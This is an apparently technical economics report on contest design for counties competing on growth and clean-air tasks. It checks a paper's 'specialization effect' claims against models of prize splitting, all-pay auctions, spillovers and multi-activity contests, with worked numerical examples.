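The table shows what county A gains by doubling its effort when every other county makes 1 unit of effort. It also shows total effort in equilibrium when there are two prizes of one half.

| Contest for four counties | A's chance at equal efforts | A's chance if it doubles its effort | Total effort in equilibrium |
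|---|---|---|---|
| One contest, successive draws of winners | 50% | 70% | 0.58 |
| Two pairs, one prize each | 50% | 67% | 0.50 |
| One contest, both winners selected at once | 50% | 60% | 0.25 |
| One contest, losers removed one at a time | 50% | 60% | 0.25 |

A larger rise in A's chance gives it a stronger reason to work. The grand contest gives A a stronger reason than a pair does under successive draws, but a weaker one under either alternative, which reverses Fu and Lu's result.

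For both alternatives, Chowdhury and Kim prove that removing a group's least valuable prize raises the group's effort, so each group should have only one prize. If the prizes are identical, the organiser should divide the contestants evenly into one group per prize, as long as each group has at least two contestants. If the prizes are very unequal, it can be better to discard one. With prizes of 0.7 and 0.3, two pairs of counties exert a total effort of 0.50, while all four counties competing for the 0.7 prize alone exert 0.525.

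The reversal matters only if the organiser has to award several prizes. If the province can combine the two halves into one prize of 1, all three procedures are identical and the four counties exert 0.75 units of effort in total, more than any other entry in the table.

Fu and Lu assume identical contestants, but provinces sometimes group counties because their circumstances differ. According to Zhang, Anhui sorted its counties into four categories in 2012 and rewarded the best in each. Suppose two counties have a unit cost of 1 and two have a unit cost of 4. In a single contest for a prize of 1, the high-cost counties make no effort and the low-cost counties make a total effort of 0.50. If each pair instead competes separately for half the prize, total effort is 0.06 in the high-cost pair and 0.25 in the low-cost pair. Grouping leads the high-cost counties to compete, but reduces total effort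 across all four counties from 0.50 to 0.31.

When ability is private and ranking is exact, the answer again depends on the cost function. In *Contest Architecture*, Moldovanu and Sela (2004) find that a single contest with one prize produces the most total effort under linear costs, but that splitting contestants into separate groups can produce more under convex costs. An organiser who cares only about the best performance may prefer two divisions with a final between their winners, if there are enough contestants. Mengxi Zhang adds that an organiser who can choose the prizes freely never needs groups to raise total effort, even under convex costs.

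### Does Fu and Lu's result apply to tasks?

Zhang cites Fu and Lu for the claim that splitting a fixed prize across several tasks can reduce total effort when competitors are alike. On this view, when a province adds tasks, smaller prizes weaken incentives but specialisation strengthens them.

Fu and Lu's theorem does not support this use. In their model, splitting a contest changes who competes with whom, because each contestant can enter only one of the smaller contests. When a province adds a clean-air ranking, every county stays in the growth ranking and competes for both prizes. In the four-county example with linear costs, separating the counties into pairs lowers total effort from 0.75 to 0.50, but dividing the prize between two tasks leaves it at 0.75.

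Zhang argues that these earlier models effectively have a single task, because their tasks differ only in their prizes. But under Zhang's cost function, dividing a prize between two identical tasks differs from dividing it within one. When no cap binds, dividing it between two tasks raises the total effort of identical counties by 41%, even though none of them can have a comparative advantage. The loss that Zhang weighs against the specialisation effect therefore does not arise in Zhang's model.

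Zhang treats results about dividing a prize between ranks as if they were about dividing it between tasks. Moldovanu and Sela's model divides prize money between ranks on one task, but Zhang takes its result on convex costs as support for having more tasks. Zhang also describes the model as having two competitors, but with only two, a single prize is always best. Fu, Wang and Wu's work on risk aversion also concerns several prizes within one contest, but Zhang reads it as a comparison between single-task and multi-task contests.

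Splitting a prize across tasks can still lower total effort under other assumptions. It does so in the example with additive luck and one quadratic cost on total effort, and also when each extra unit of effort on a task costs a county less than the one before. To tell whether a real province would lose effort this way, we would need to know how its counties' costs rise with effort, whether the same staff work on both tasks, and how luck affects the rankings.

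## Can a new task with its own prize raise effort on the old ones?

Suppose the province leaves its growth prize as it is and adds a clean-air ranking with its own prize. Zhang argues that the counties will work harder on growth as well as on clean air. Under the share rule, total effort on growth cannot rise if growth was the only task before and costs are convex, although some counties may work harder on it. Total effort on growth can rise if luck matters less than it does under the share rule, or if work on one task also counts toward the other.

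### The specialization effect

Zhang calls the gain from adding tasks the "specialization effect" and derives it from comparative advantage. When growth is the only task, a county with high costs there has little chance of winning. A clean-air ranking adds a task at which the county is relatively good, so it has something to compete for. Zhang concludes that competition on the old task intensifies too. He gives the effect as one reason universities add special entrance examinations and employers compete on benefits as well as pay.

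The paper makes the claim in three versions that differ in strength. According to the abstract, competitors choose higher effort on both the old task and the new one. According to the introduction, competitors who stay on the old task improve their performance there. The theory section ends with the weaker claim that some competitors increase their effort on each task. This must be true of the new task, because nobody worked on it before.

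The reasoning doesn't explain why effort on the old task would rise. If county B moves effort from growth to clean air because clean air suits it better, county A faces less competition on growth, which gives A no reason to work harder on it.

### Checking the formulas for two counties

Zhang supports the claim with formulas for the total effort of two competitors when each prize is worth 1. The table compares them with the formulas that follow from the paper's own first-order conditions, in this report's notation. The numbers are for the counties with opposite strengths, where A's coefficients are 1 for growth and 4 for clean air, and B's are 4 and 1.

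| Total effort on growth | Published formula | From the first-order conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Growth alone | 1/(c_1A·c_1B)^(1/4) = 0.707 | The same |
| Growth alone, with a handicap that evens the odds | ½√c_1A + ½√c_1B = 1.5 | 1/(2√c_1A) + 1/(2√c_1B) = 0.75 |
| Growth after the province adds clean air, slack caps | ½√c_1A + (c_2A/c_2B)^(1/4)/(4(√c_2B + √c_1A)) = 0.677 | 1/(c_1A·c_1B)^(1/4) = 0.707 |

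With the handicap, the province weights the efforts so that each county wins half the time. The first-order condition, c_1k·e_1k² = P_1A·P_1B, then gives each county an effort of 1/(2√c_1k). Zhang's expression for total effort, derived earlier in the paper, gives the same answer, but the published table has √c_1k where it should have 1/√c_1k. As printed, the formula makes effort rise with cost, so two counties with cost coefficients of 100 would each put in 5 units, at a cost of 1,250, to compete for a prize of 1.

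Zhang is still right that this handicap raises effort. The corrected total is the average of 1/√c_1A and 1/√c_1B, and the total without a handicap is their geometric mean, which is never larger than the average. In the example, the handicap raises total effort by 6%, but under the published formula total effort would more than double.

The last row matters most for the specialization effect. The published formula for growth includes both counties' costs on clean air but leaves out B's cost on growth. When the caps don't bind, however, the tasks are separate contests, so adding clean air doesn't change either county's effort on growth. A puts in 0.471 and B puts in 0.236 with or without it.

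To prove that A works harder, Zhang adds a positive term to ½√c_1A and observes that the sum is larger. The first-order conditions do not produce that term. Even if we accept the published formulas, total effort on growth in this example falls from 0.707 to 0.677.

Zhang's general model also fixes the sum of the prizes at 1, so a second task would halve the growth prize and cut effort on growth by 29%. The two-competitor formulas keep the growth prize at 1, which favours the claim more.

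### Why total effort cannot rise under the share rule

The result for slack caps also holds for binding caps and for any number of competitors. It needs five assumptions: there is only one old task, its prize stays the same, the share rule applies, costs are convex, and effort on one task neither counts toward the other nor lowers the cost of effort there. The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that total effort on growth rises.

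1. Let total effort on growth rise from E to some larger E′, and take any county that had a positive chance of winning before, P.
2. If this county's chance stayed the same or rose, its effort must have risen, because effort equals the chance of winning times total effort.
3. A county already at its cap could not have done this. For any other county, the marginal cost of growth is now at least as high as before. Its effort there is larger, and the new task can only add to the cost by using scarce capacity or the same staff.
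4. The county's marginal gain on growth, y·(1 − P)/E, is now smaller, because total effort is larger and 1 − P is no larger. Gain and cost were equal before, so the county would now want to cut back. Its chance must therefore have fallen.
5. A county that stayed out before still stays out, because its first unit of effort would earn y/E′, which is less than y/E.

Every competitor's chance of winning the prize would then have fallen or stayed at zero, so the chances would add up to less than one. That is impossible because someone must win, so total effort on growth cannot have risen.

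The argument applies when each task has its own cost, when total effort has a single convex cost, and when competitors have fixed budgets with no other use. If there are several old tasks and caps bind, it does not apply to each old task separately, because a new task can shift effort from one old task to another.

For example, suppose effort has no cost and growth and clean air are both old tasks with prizes of 1. County B has 3 units of effort to divide between them. It faces C on growth and A on clean air, each with 1 unit of effort, and puts 1.5 into each task. A third task is then added, and A moves most of its effort there, leaving 0.25 on clean air. B responds by shifting some effort from clean air to growth, so that it puts 1.83 into growth and 1.17 into clean air. If C can compete only on growth and still puts its 1 unit there, total effort on growth rises from 2.5 to 2.83, while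 total effort on clean air falls from 2.5 to 1.42.

### Who works harder when the favourite is drawn away

With a single old task, one county may work harder on it even though the total falls. Suppose A's cost coefficients are 1 on both growth and clean air, while B's are 4 on growth and 100 on clean air. Each prize is worth 1, and each county has an effort cap of 0.5. Solving the first-order conditions gives the following equilibrium.

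| | Growth alone | Growth and clean air |
|---|---|---|
| A's effort on growth | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| B's effort on growth | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Total effort on growth | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| A's chance of winning growth | 67% | 55% |
| A's effort on clean air | – | 0.19 |
| B's effort on clean air | – | 0.04 |

With two tasks, A reaches its effort cap, so each unit it puts into growth is one less for clean air. B is still below its cap. If B kept its old effort on growth after A cut back, its marginal gain there would rise from 0.94 to 1.04 per unit, while its marginal cost would stay at 0.94. B therefore raises its effort on growth by about 5%, which makes up for only a small part of A's reduction.

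In this example the underdog is the county that works harder on growth. Zhang's formulas predict instead that the county with the advantage on the old task works harder once its rival has a better use for its effort. Under the share rule, the favourite reduces its effort when its rival does, because its lead is safer. Suppose costs are linear, the prize is 1, and A, the favourite, has a unit cost of 1 on growth. If the pull of a new task raises B's unit cost on growth from 4 to 8, B's effort falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and A's falls from 0.16 to 0.10.

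When both counties are short of capacity, a new task can lead both to put less effort into the old one. This can happen even when the counties have opposite strengths, a case that fits Zhang's account exactly because B has a clear advantage on the new task. Under a cap of 0.5, adding clean air reduces A's effort on growth from 0.47 to 0.31 and B's from 0.24 to 0.19.

In larger contests, most competitors may work harder on an old task while total effort on it falls. If ten equal counties have slack caps and quadratic costs with a coefficient of 1, and the growth prize is 1, each puts 0.300 into growth. If a new task then draws one county away completely, each of the other nine raises its growth effort to 0.314, but the total falls from 3.00 to 2.83. A researcher who followed only those nine would record a rise of about 5%.

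The underdog can gain a lot when the favourite divides its effort. In the table above, B's chance of winning growth rises from 33% to 45%. *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) studies a Blotto game in which either player can first add battlefields. The stronger player never adds any, but the weaker player adds them to spread its rival's forces more thinly if its own resources are small enough relative to its rival's.

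### Does a more even contest bring out more effort?

The specialization effect rests on the idea that contestants work harder when a contest is closer. Whether total effort rises depends on what makes the contest closer. In the share-rule model of *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, where the abler contestant's effort is more effective, both contestants work harder as the gap in ability narrows.

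Suppose each unit of effort costs 1, the prize is 1 and A's effort counts four times as much as B's. Each county then puts in 0.16. If running two programmes makes A's officials less effective, so that their effort counts only twice as much as B's, each county puts in 0.22. The counties' combined hours rise from 0.32 to 0.44, but once we weight A's hours by their effectiveness, the total falls from 0.80 to 0.67, as the proof implies. Effort on growth would therefore appear to rise in a record of hours worked but fall in a record of results.

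By contrast, a new task that uses some of A's capacity raises the cost of A's effort. Under the share rule, this makes the contest closer but reduces total effort. Under exact ranking, total effort can rise instead.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, show how to translate costs into valuations. A competitor with a unit cost of 4 and a prize of 1 behaves like one with a unit cost of 1 and a prize of 1/4. We can therefore use the formulas in Yoon (2017), in *On asymmetry in all-pay auctions*, for two competitors who value a prize differently. If v_s is the higher valuation and v_w the lower, expected total effort is

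v_w/2 + v_w²/(2v_s)

where the first term is the stronger competitor's expected effort and the second is the weaker one's.

Let the growth prize be 1 and B's unit cost be 4. A's unit cost on growth is 1 before the province adds clean air as a task. Suppose the new task takes up some of A's capacity, with the same effect as raising this cost to 2. The table also shows larger increases.

| A's unit cost on growth | Exact ranking: A's expected effort | Exact ranking: B's expected effort | Exact ranking: total | Share rule: total |
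|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.156 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.188 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.083 |

When A's cost rises from 1 to 2, total effort rises by 20% under exact ranking and falls by 17% under the share rule. B would never put in more than 0.25 units, since that much effort would cost it the whole value of the prize. Under exact ranking, as long as A is the stronger county, its effort is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.25. This distribution keeps B indifferent between effort levels in that range, so it depends on B's cost and not on A's.

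B's effort depends on A's cost in the same way. A is willing to choose any effort in the range only if its chance of winning rises just fast enough to cover the cost of additional effort. When A's unit cost is 1, its chance must rise by 25 percentage points over the range, so B competes a quarter of the time and otherwise makes no effort. When A's unit cost is 2, its chance must rise by 50 points, so B competes half the time.

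Yoon separates the effects of the competitors' combined valuation and the ratio between their valuations. Expected total effort is half the sum of the two valuations, multiplied by the ratio of the lower to the higher. When A's cost rises from 1 to 2, the sum falls from 1.25 to 0.75, but the ratio doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, so expected total effort rises from about 0.16 to 0.19. Once A's cost passes B's, any further rise makes the contest less even and reduces total effort.

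This is an illustration, not a full two-task equilibrium. It treats the incentive to work on clean air as a fixed cost of 1 per unit of A's effort on growth. In a real second contest, that cost would depend on the clean-air prize, B's effort on clean air, and how much capacity A had left after randomly choosing its effort on growth.

*Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2025) constructs full equilibria for two competitors with effort caps under exact ranking. In one example, each competitor has a cap of 1, a unit of effort costs 1 and each prize is worth 3. With one task, both put their full unit into it. With two tasks, each competitor's effort on the first is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the rest of the unit goes to the second. Adding the second task therefore halves each competitor's average effort on the first, from 1 to 0.5.

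With unequal caps, adding a second task can instead leave effort on the first unchanged, so effort rises in neither case. Suppose both prizes are worth 1 and the caps are 1 and 0.8. In Liu and colleagues' construction, the competitor with the larger cap puts an average of 0.48 into the first task and its rival an average of 0.32, with or without the second task. Each competitor keeps its total effort under its cap by making a low effort on one task whenever it makes a high effort on the other.

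### A complete example under a noisy ranking

Adding a task with its own prize can raise effort on the old one in a full two-task equilibrium if the ranking is noisy but luck plays a limited role. The following constructed example tests this claim and does not come from a published paper.

On growth, the prize is 1 and costs are quadratic, with a coefficient of 1 for A and 2.5 for B. The difference between the counties' random shocks is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.35, and each county has an effort cap of 0.9. When growth is the only task, A puts in 0.633 and B 0.253, for a total of 0.886.

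The province then adds clean air with a prize of 1 and coefficients of 1 for A and 5 for B. To keep the calculation simple, luck on clean air is spread evenly, so each unit of effort adds 50 percentage points to a county's chance of winning. A would like to put 0.5 into clean air but reaches its cap first. In equilibrium it puts 0.288 into clean air and 0.612 into growth. B puts 0.1 into clean air and raises its effort on growth to 0.329. Total effort on growth rises 6%, from 0.886 to 0.941.

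Extra effort is worth most when the two results are likely to be close. As A reduces its effort on growth and B responds, the gap between their efforts narrows from 0.38 to 0.28. This raises the marginal gain from effort on growth from 0.63 to 0.82 for both counties. The stronger incentive offsets most of the effect of clean air on A's growth effort, so A cuts that effort by only 0.02 units while B adds 0.08.

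The result disappears when luck matters more. If the standard deviation is 1 instead of 0.35, and the cap is 0.8 so that it still binds on A, adding clean air reduces total effort on growth from 0.54 to 0.50.

Luck matters in a similar way under the Tullock rule. With two competitors and linear costs, a rise in the favourite's unit cost never increases total effort if the discriminatory power, r, is at most 1. If r is above 1, it can increase total effort when the favourite is strong enough. The gain is tiny, however, as long as the contest has an equilibrium in which neither competitor randomises. A 10% rise in the favourite's cost then adds at most about 0.1% to total effort.

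### When work on the old task also counts on the new one

We have assumed so far that effort on growth does nothing for clean air. But some work serves both, as when a county replaces old factories with cleaner, more productive ones. The clean-air prize then adds to the reward for working on growth, so total effort on growth can rise even under the share rule.

We can calculate the effect for two players with linear costs using the model of spillovers in Dziubiński and colleagues. Suppose two equal counties each have a unit cost of 1, and each task has a prize of 1. When growth is the only task, their total effort on it is 0.50. The table shows what happens when the province adds clean air as a second task and each unit of effort on growth also counts as some fraction of a unit on clean air.

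| Value of a unit of growth effort on clean air | Total effort on growth | Total direct effort on clean air |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |

Overall effort is 1 in every row. Dziubiński and colleagues prove that if both players have the same spillovers, these have no effect on the players' total efforts, chances of winning or payoffs. Under the share rule, each player's total effort is

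Σ_i y_i·P_iA·P_iB/c_k

where c_k is that player's unit cost on every task. Spillovers can change overall effort only by changing the chances, and equal spillovers leave the chances as they were. They do change how the counties divide their effort. A unit spent on growth now earns something on clean air too, so the counties shift effort towards growth.

Unequal spillovers can make both counties work harder on growth. Suppose A's unit cost is 1 and B's is 4 on both tasks, and only B's growth effort carries over to clean air, at a rate of 0.25. Compared with a contest over growth alone, A's growth effort rises from 0.16 to 0.19 and B's from 0.04 to 0.06, so the total rises from 0.20 to 0.25. For B, the spillover works like a cut in the cost of growth effort from 4 to 3, and A works harder because its lead is less secure. This is the outcome Zhang describes, but it would not occur without the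 overlap between the tasks.

Dziubiński and colleagues reach a related conclusion about an organiser who can choose the spillovers. When all prizes are equal, total effort is highest if the low-cost player has no spillovers and the high-cost player has just enough to make every contest even.

### When work on the new task also counts on the old one

Spillovers in the other direction can raise results on the old task while reducing the effort competitors direct at it. Amegashie (2018), in *Quantity-cum-Quality Contests*, studies competitors who can win one prize for the quantity of their output and another for its quality. For example, a scholar's best papers count towards both quality and quantity, but ordinary papers, however many there are, count only towards quantity.

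In the model, N identical competitors face the share rule and linear costs. A unit of quantity costs α, and a unit of quality costs a higher amount, β. Each unit of quality also counts as r units of quantity (here r is a conversion rate, not the discriminatory power). The prizes are V for quantity and W for quality.

If competitors still produce some quantity directly, the first-order conditions give a total quantity, including converted quality, of

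(N − 1)·V/(N·α)

This is the same as when the quantity prize stands alone. At the margin, competitors can still add to their quantity at a cost of α, so the new prize changes how they produce it without changing the total. They stop producing quantity directly if quality is cheap enough, which happens when

β ≤ α·r·(1 + W/V)

Total quantity is then r·(N − 1)·(V + W)/(N·β), which is higher than before unless the two sides of the condition are exactly equal.

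In an example with two competitors, both prizes are 1, a unit of quantity costs 1 and the conversion rate is 1. With the quantity prize alone, the competitors produce 0.50 units of quantity in total. If a unit of quality costs 3, adding the quality prize reduces direct production of quantity to 0.25, and quality supplies the other 0.25. If a unit of quality costs 1.5, they stop producing quantity directly but produce 0.67 units of quality, all of which count as quantity, so the quantity score rises by a third.

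Amegashie finds that a higher conversion rate raises total quality and leaves total quantity unchanged as long as competitors still produce quantity directly, but raises measured quantity and leaves quality unchanged once they produce only quality. Amegashie adds that a binding budget reduces effort on quantity but may leave effort on quality unchanged.

### When tasks draw on the same abilities

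Tasks can also conflict, as when a county expands heavy industry to increase growth and worsens its air quality. *Effort Decisions in Contests with Shared Attributes* (He, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) covers both overlap and conflict. Each contest rewards a different mix of attributes, such as technical skill and showmanship, and contestants bear quadratic costs to change their attributes. Two contests are positively correlated if the lowest-cost way to raise a contestant's score in one also raises their score in the other, and negatively correlated if it lowers their score in the other.

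The table shows what their formulas give for two identical contestants and two prizes of 1. A correlation of 1 means the contests reward exactly the same things, and −1 means they reward exact opposites. The last column assumes that luck is equally large in both contests and large enough for contestants to choose definite efforts.

| Correlation with the new contest | Exact ranking: average score on the old task | Very noisy ranking: old-task score compared with the old task alone |
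|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 150% |
| 1 | 0.94 | 200% |

Under exact ranking, the average score with the old task alone is 0.67. Adding a new contest leaves this average unchanged if the two contests are uncorrelated and raises it if they are positively correlated. When the contests reward exact opposites, anything a contestant does to win one prize helps its rival win the other. If the prizes are also equal, the best plan is to do nothing and share both prizes.

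If an opposite contest has a smaller prize than the old one, contestants still put some effort into the old task. When there are two contestants, they compete as if for the difference between the prizes. If the new prize is 0.5, the average score on the old task falls from 0.67 to 0.47.

These results are for identical contestants. He and colleagues also consider contestants who differ only in how strongly the two contests are correlated for them, where the correlation is positive for everyone. Under exact ranking, if all the correlations are common knowledge, only the contestants with the two highest correlations make any effort. If each contestant's correlation is private, everyone has a chance of winning.

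## Can a new activity raise effort on the old ones when all count towards one prize?

If the province awards a single prize for growth and clean air together, adding clean air to the assessment can make both counties work harder on growth. In the model below, this happens exactly when the new activity brings the counties' overall chances of winning closer to even. Zhang's idea that strength on a new task can revive competition on an old one therefore works better with a shared prize than with separate prizes. With separate prizes, total effort on a single old task cannot rise under the share rule.

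*Multi-activity contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2010) models two players who compete for one prize through several activities. For example, firms may seek a government contract by becoming more efficient and by lobbying, and researchers may improve a paper's content and its exposition.

### Activities that multiply

Let the prize be worth v, and let each unit of effort on activity i cost county k a constant amount, c_ik. A county's efforts multiply together to give its influence:

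F_k = e_1k^α_1 × e_2k^α_2 × …

Its chance of winning is its share of the two counties' influence:

P_A = F_A/(F_A + F_B)

The exponent α_i measures how strongly effort on activity i affects the result. (In the fixed-budget model, the same letter stood for A's advantage on a task.) With one activity, the contest follows the Tullock rule with discriminatory power α_1. With several, the contest's discriminatory power is α, the sum of the exponents.

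If growth and clean air both have an exponent of 1/2, influence is the square root of the product of the two efforts. A county that puts 4 units into growth and 1 into clean air has an influence of 2. A rival that puts 1 unit into each has an influence of 1, so the first county wins two times in three. If the first county moved all 5 units to growth, its influence would fall to zero and it would be certain to lose, as would any county that put nothing into one activity while its rival put some effort into both.

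Arbatskaya and Mialon derive the product form from a set of axioms. The most important axiom says that if both players multiply their efforts on any one activity by the same number, their chances of winning stay the same, so it makes no difference whether we measure clean-air work in hours or minutes. Together with the other axioms, this rules out adding up efforts across activities.

To model a contest without clean air, Arbatskaya and Mialon limit both players to the same tiny amount of clean-air effort, which cancels out of the odds. They can't set this effort to zero because a player who puts no effort into clean air forfeits the prize. They model a ban on an activity in the same way.

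### Why both counties spend the same on each activity

Another unit of effort on activity i raises A's chance of winning at the rate α_i·P_A·P_B/e_iA. At the best plan, the value of this gain equals the unit's cost:

α_i·v·P_A·P_B/e_iA = c_iA

The same condition holds for B. Multiplying each by the county's own effort gives

c_iA·e_iA = c_iB·e_iB = α_i·v·P_A·P_B

The two counties therefore spend the same amount as each other on each activity, even if one is much better at it. A 1% increase in effort shifts the odds by the same factor whichever county makes it, so in equilibrium that 1% must cost both counties the same.

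Equal spending means that the ratio of A's effort to B's is c_iB/c_iA. Putting these ratios into the influence formula gives the odds of B beating A:

Θ = P_B/P_A = (c_1A/c_1B)^α_1 × (c_2A/c_2B)^α_2 × …

Θ measures B's overall strength relative to A's. A is the favourite if Θ is below 1, and B is the favourite if it is above 1. Since P_A is 1/(1 + Θ) and P_B is Θ/(1 + Θ), each county's effort is

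e_ik = α_i·v·Θ/(c_ik·(1 + Θ)²)

A county divides its spending among activities in proportion to their exponents, whatever its costs. If two activities have the same exponent, it spends the same on each and so makes more effort on the cheaper one. Among equally influential activities, competitors therefore always work hardest on the one that is cheapest for them, which they may not do when each activity has its own prize.

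An equilibrium in definite efforts exists whenever α is at most 1. If α is between 1 and 2, it exists only if Θ lies between α − 1 and 1/(α − 1). When α is 1.5, for instance, it exists only if the favourite's chance of winning is at most two-thirds. No such equilibrium exists if α is above 2. Each new activity adds its exponent to α, so the formula applies only to contests with a limited number of activities.

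### When a new activity raises effort on the old ones

Adding clean air doesn't change growth's exponent, the prize or the counties' costs on growth. It can affect growth effort only through P_A·P_B, the product of the counties' chances of winning, which is largest when those chances are even. A new activity therefore raises total effort on the old ones if and only if it brings the competitors' chances closer to even, which is Arbatskaya and Mialon's balance theorem. Both counties' efforts on every old activity change in the same proportion.

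If B is far behind on growth but good at clean air, counting clean air towards the prize gives B a realistic chance of winning. Extra work on growth is then more likely to decide who wins, so both counties do more of it.

This example applies the formula to a prize of 1 and two activities, growth and clean air, each with an exponent of 1/2. The cost of a unit of effort on growth is 1 for A and 4 for B. Their costs on clean air vary across the table.

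| A's unit cost on clean air | B's unit cost on clean air | A's overall chance of winning | Total effort on growth | Change in growth effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clean-air activity | No clean-air activity | 67% | 0.139 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 0.100 | −28% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 0.139 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 0.156 | +12.5% |
| 16 | 1 | 33% | 0.139 | 0 |
| 64 | 1 | 20% | 0.100 | −28% |

If clean air favours A, which is already ahead, growth effort falls. If it favours neither county, growth effort stays the same. Growth effort rises if clean air favours B, unless B's advantage is so large that B becomes at least as strong a favourite as A was.

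No new activity could raise growth effort by more than 12.5% in this example, because the original contest was not very uneven. If A had started with a 90% chance, an activity that made the contest even would have raised growth effort by 178%.

The theorem also holds if each activity has its own quadratic cost, because the change of units described earlier makes the costs linear and halves the exponents. But the effects are smaller. With the same numbers as cost coefficients, growth effort rises by 1.5% when clean air favours B and falls by 4% when it favours A.

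The theorem fails if the counties have fixed budgets with no other use. Each county then maximizes its influence by dividing its budget in proportion to the exponents. Adding clean air with the same exponent as growth halves both counties' growth effort, no matter how much closer it makes the contest. The 12.5% rise is possible only if counties can increase their total effort when the contest becomes closer.

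Drugov and Ryvkin showed that a closer contest does not always increase effort, so the theorem also depends on the form of luck.

### Total spending can rise while old effort falls

Each county spends α·v·P_A·P_B over all activities. A new activity raises α, which raises spending, but it may make the contest less even, which lowers spending. In the example, the two counties together spend 0.22 when growth is the only activity. Adding the clean-air activity that favours A cuts growth effort by 28% but raises total spending to 0.32. An activity that favours neither county would instead raise the total to 0.44, and one that makes the contest even would raise it to 0.50.

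Only a very one-sided activity would lower total spending. With growth costs as before, A's unit cost on clean air would have to be less than about a twelfth of B's, or B's less than about 1/188 of A's. The second limit is more extreme because B starts as the underdog, so its advantage on clean air must cancel A's lead before it can make the contest less even.

For two equal players, a new activity does not affect effort on the old ones, so its full cost is added to what they already spend. If every activity has an exponent of 1/2, the players together spend a quarter of the prize's value with one activity and half of it with two. With four, they spend the prize's full value, and neither gains anything from competing.

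Arbatskaya and Mialon apply this to lobbying. Suppose two firms compete for government favours, and the more efficient firm is also somewhat better at lobbying. Allowing lobbying then reduces work on efficiency and raises the firms' total costs. If the less efficient firm is the better lobbyist, allowing lobbying can increase work on efficiency. They conclude that an organiser who wants to maximise productive effort should leave an unproductive activity unrestricted if and only if it balances the contest.

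That rule takes no account of who wins. In the example, clean air makes the contest even, which raises B's chance of winning from 33% to 50%. If growth stands for efficiency and clean air for lobbying, the less efficient firm now wins half the time. A government that cares about the quality of the winner might restrict lobbying, even though firms would then do less to improve their efficiency.

### Why both counties may want a ban and still break it

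The table gives each county's payoff in the same example.

| Unit costs on clean air (A, B) | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No clean-air activity | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 1, 4 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 1, 1 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 4, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If both counties have a unit cost of 1 on clean air, the new activity leaves their chances of winning unchanged but lowers each county's payoff by 0.11, so both would be better off without it. If one county has a large enough advantage on clean air, it prefers to keep the activity, because its better chance of winning outweighs the extra cost.

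In this example, both counties prefer a ban if A's unit cost on clean air is between 0.47 and 3.2 times B's. Arbatskaya and Mialon prove that such a range always exists around equal costs. Their proposition states the two limits in the wrong order, but the formulas in its proof give the figures here.

Even when both counties would gain from a ban, each may break it. Suppose they agree to put no more than 0.01 units each into clean air, where both have a unit cost of 1. If A secretly doubles its effort to 0.02, its chance of winning rises from 67% to 74% at an extra cost of only 0.01. If B secretly doubles its effort instead, its chance rises from 33% to 41%. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each county gains by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it, but both are worse off if neither keeps it than if both do.

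More generally, county k would exceed an agreed limit of x units on activity i if

c_ik < α_i·v·Θ/(x·(1 + Θ)²)

where Θ is B's relative strength in the old contest. The temptation is strong when the prize is large, the limit is tight, the activity is influential and cheap, and the old contest is close. In the example, any limit below 0.11 tempts both counties.

The players may therefore need someone else to enforce the ban. For lobbying, Arbatskaya and Mialon suggest that the courts may have to do it. They doubt that government officials would, because lobbying can transfer money to them.

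### What changes if activities add up?

Hausken (2016), in *Additive Multi-Effort Contests*, argues that multiplying efforts becomes less realistic as the number of activities grows, since a player must do all of them to have a chance. A presidential campaign may win without negative advertising or people knocking on doors. Hausken instead adds up the contributions of the different activities:

F_k = d_1k·e_1k^m_1k + d_2k·e_2k^m_2k + …

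The weight d_ik and the exponent m_ik describe how effective county k's effort on activity i is. A county that skips one activity can still win through another.

Hausken solves the case where the old activity has an exponent of 1 and each new one has an exponent below 1. As long as both players still use the old activity, adding a new one reduces effort on the old one, lowers total spending and raises both players' payoffs.

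The next example is constructed to compare the two forms. The prize is 100, the weights are equal, and the exponent is 1 for growth and 1/2 for clean air. A unit of growth effort costs 1 for A and 4 for B, while a unit of clean-air effort costs 4 for A and 1 for B.

| Activities | A's effort on growth | B's effort on growth | A's chance of winning | Total spending on all activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
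| Growth alone | 16 | 4 | 80% | 32 |
| Growth and clean air, efforts add | 15.9 | 2 | 80% | 27.9 |
| Growth and clean air, efforts multiply | 22.2 | 5.6 | 67% | 66.7 |

Total effort on growth rises by 39% when efforts multiply, because B's strength on clean air makes the contest closer, but it falls by 11% when they add. In the additive case, B gets 2 units of influence from clean air at a cost of 4, while the same influence from growth would cost 8. But B still works on growth too, where another unit of influence costs 4, as before. So neither county changes its total influence, and the contest does not become closer. Clean air replaces some of the work on growth, as quality can replace quantity in Amegashie's model.

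The result can reverse if B abandons growth. Suppose clean air also has an exponent of 1, with the same costs and weights. Each county then uses only its lower-cost activity, so A stays with growth and B moves entirely to clean air. Both counties now have a cost of 1 per unit of influence, so the contest is even. A raises its growth effort from 16 to 25, and total growth effort rises from 20 to 25 even though B contributes none.

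A new activity can therefore also raise effort on an old one when influence is additive, but in this case only the favourite works harder. For this to happen, the new activity has to lower the cost of the underdog's last unit of influence, not just of the earlier units.

Which model fits better depends on how the province combines the results. If it adds up points for growth and clean air, a strong growth score can make up for a poor clean-air score, as in Hausken's model. If a county that makes no progress on clean air cannot win however much it grows, the multiplicative model fits better.

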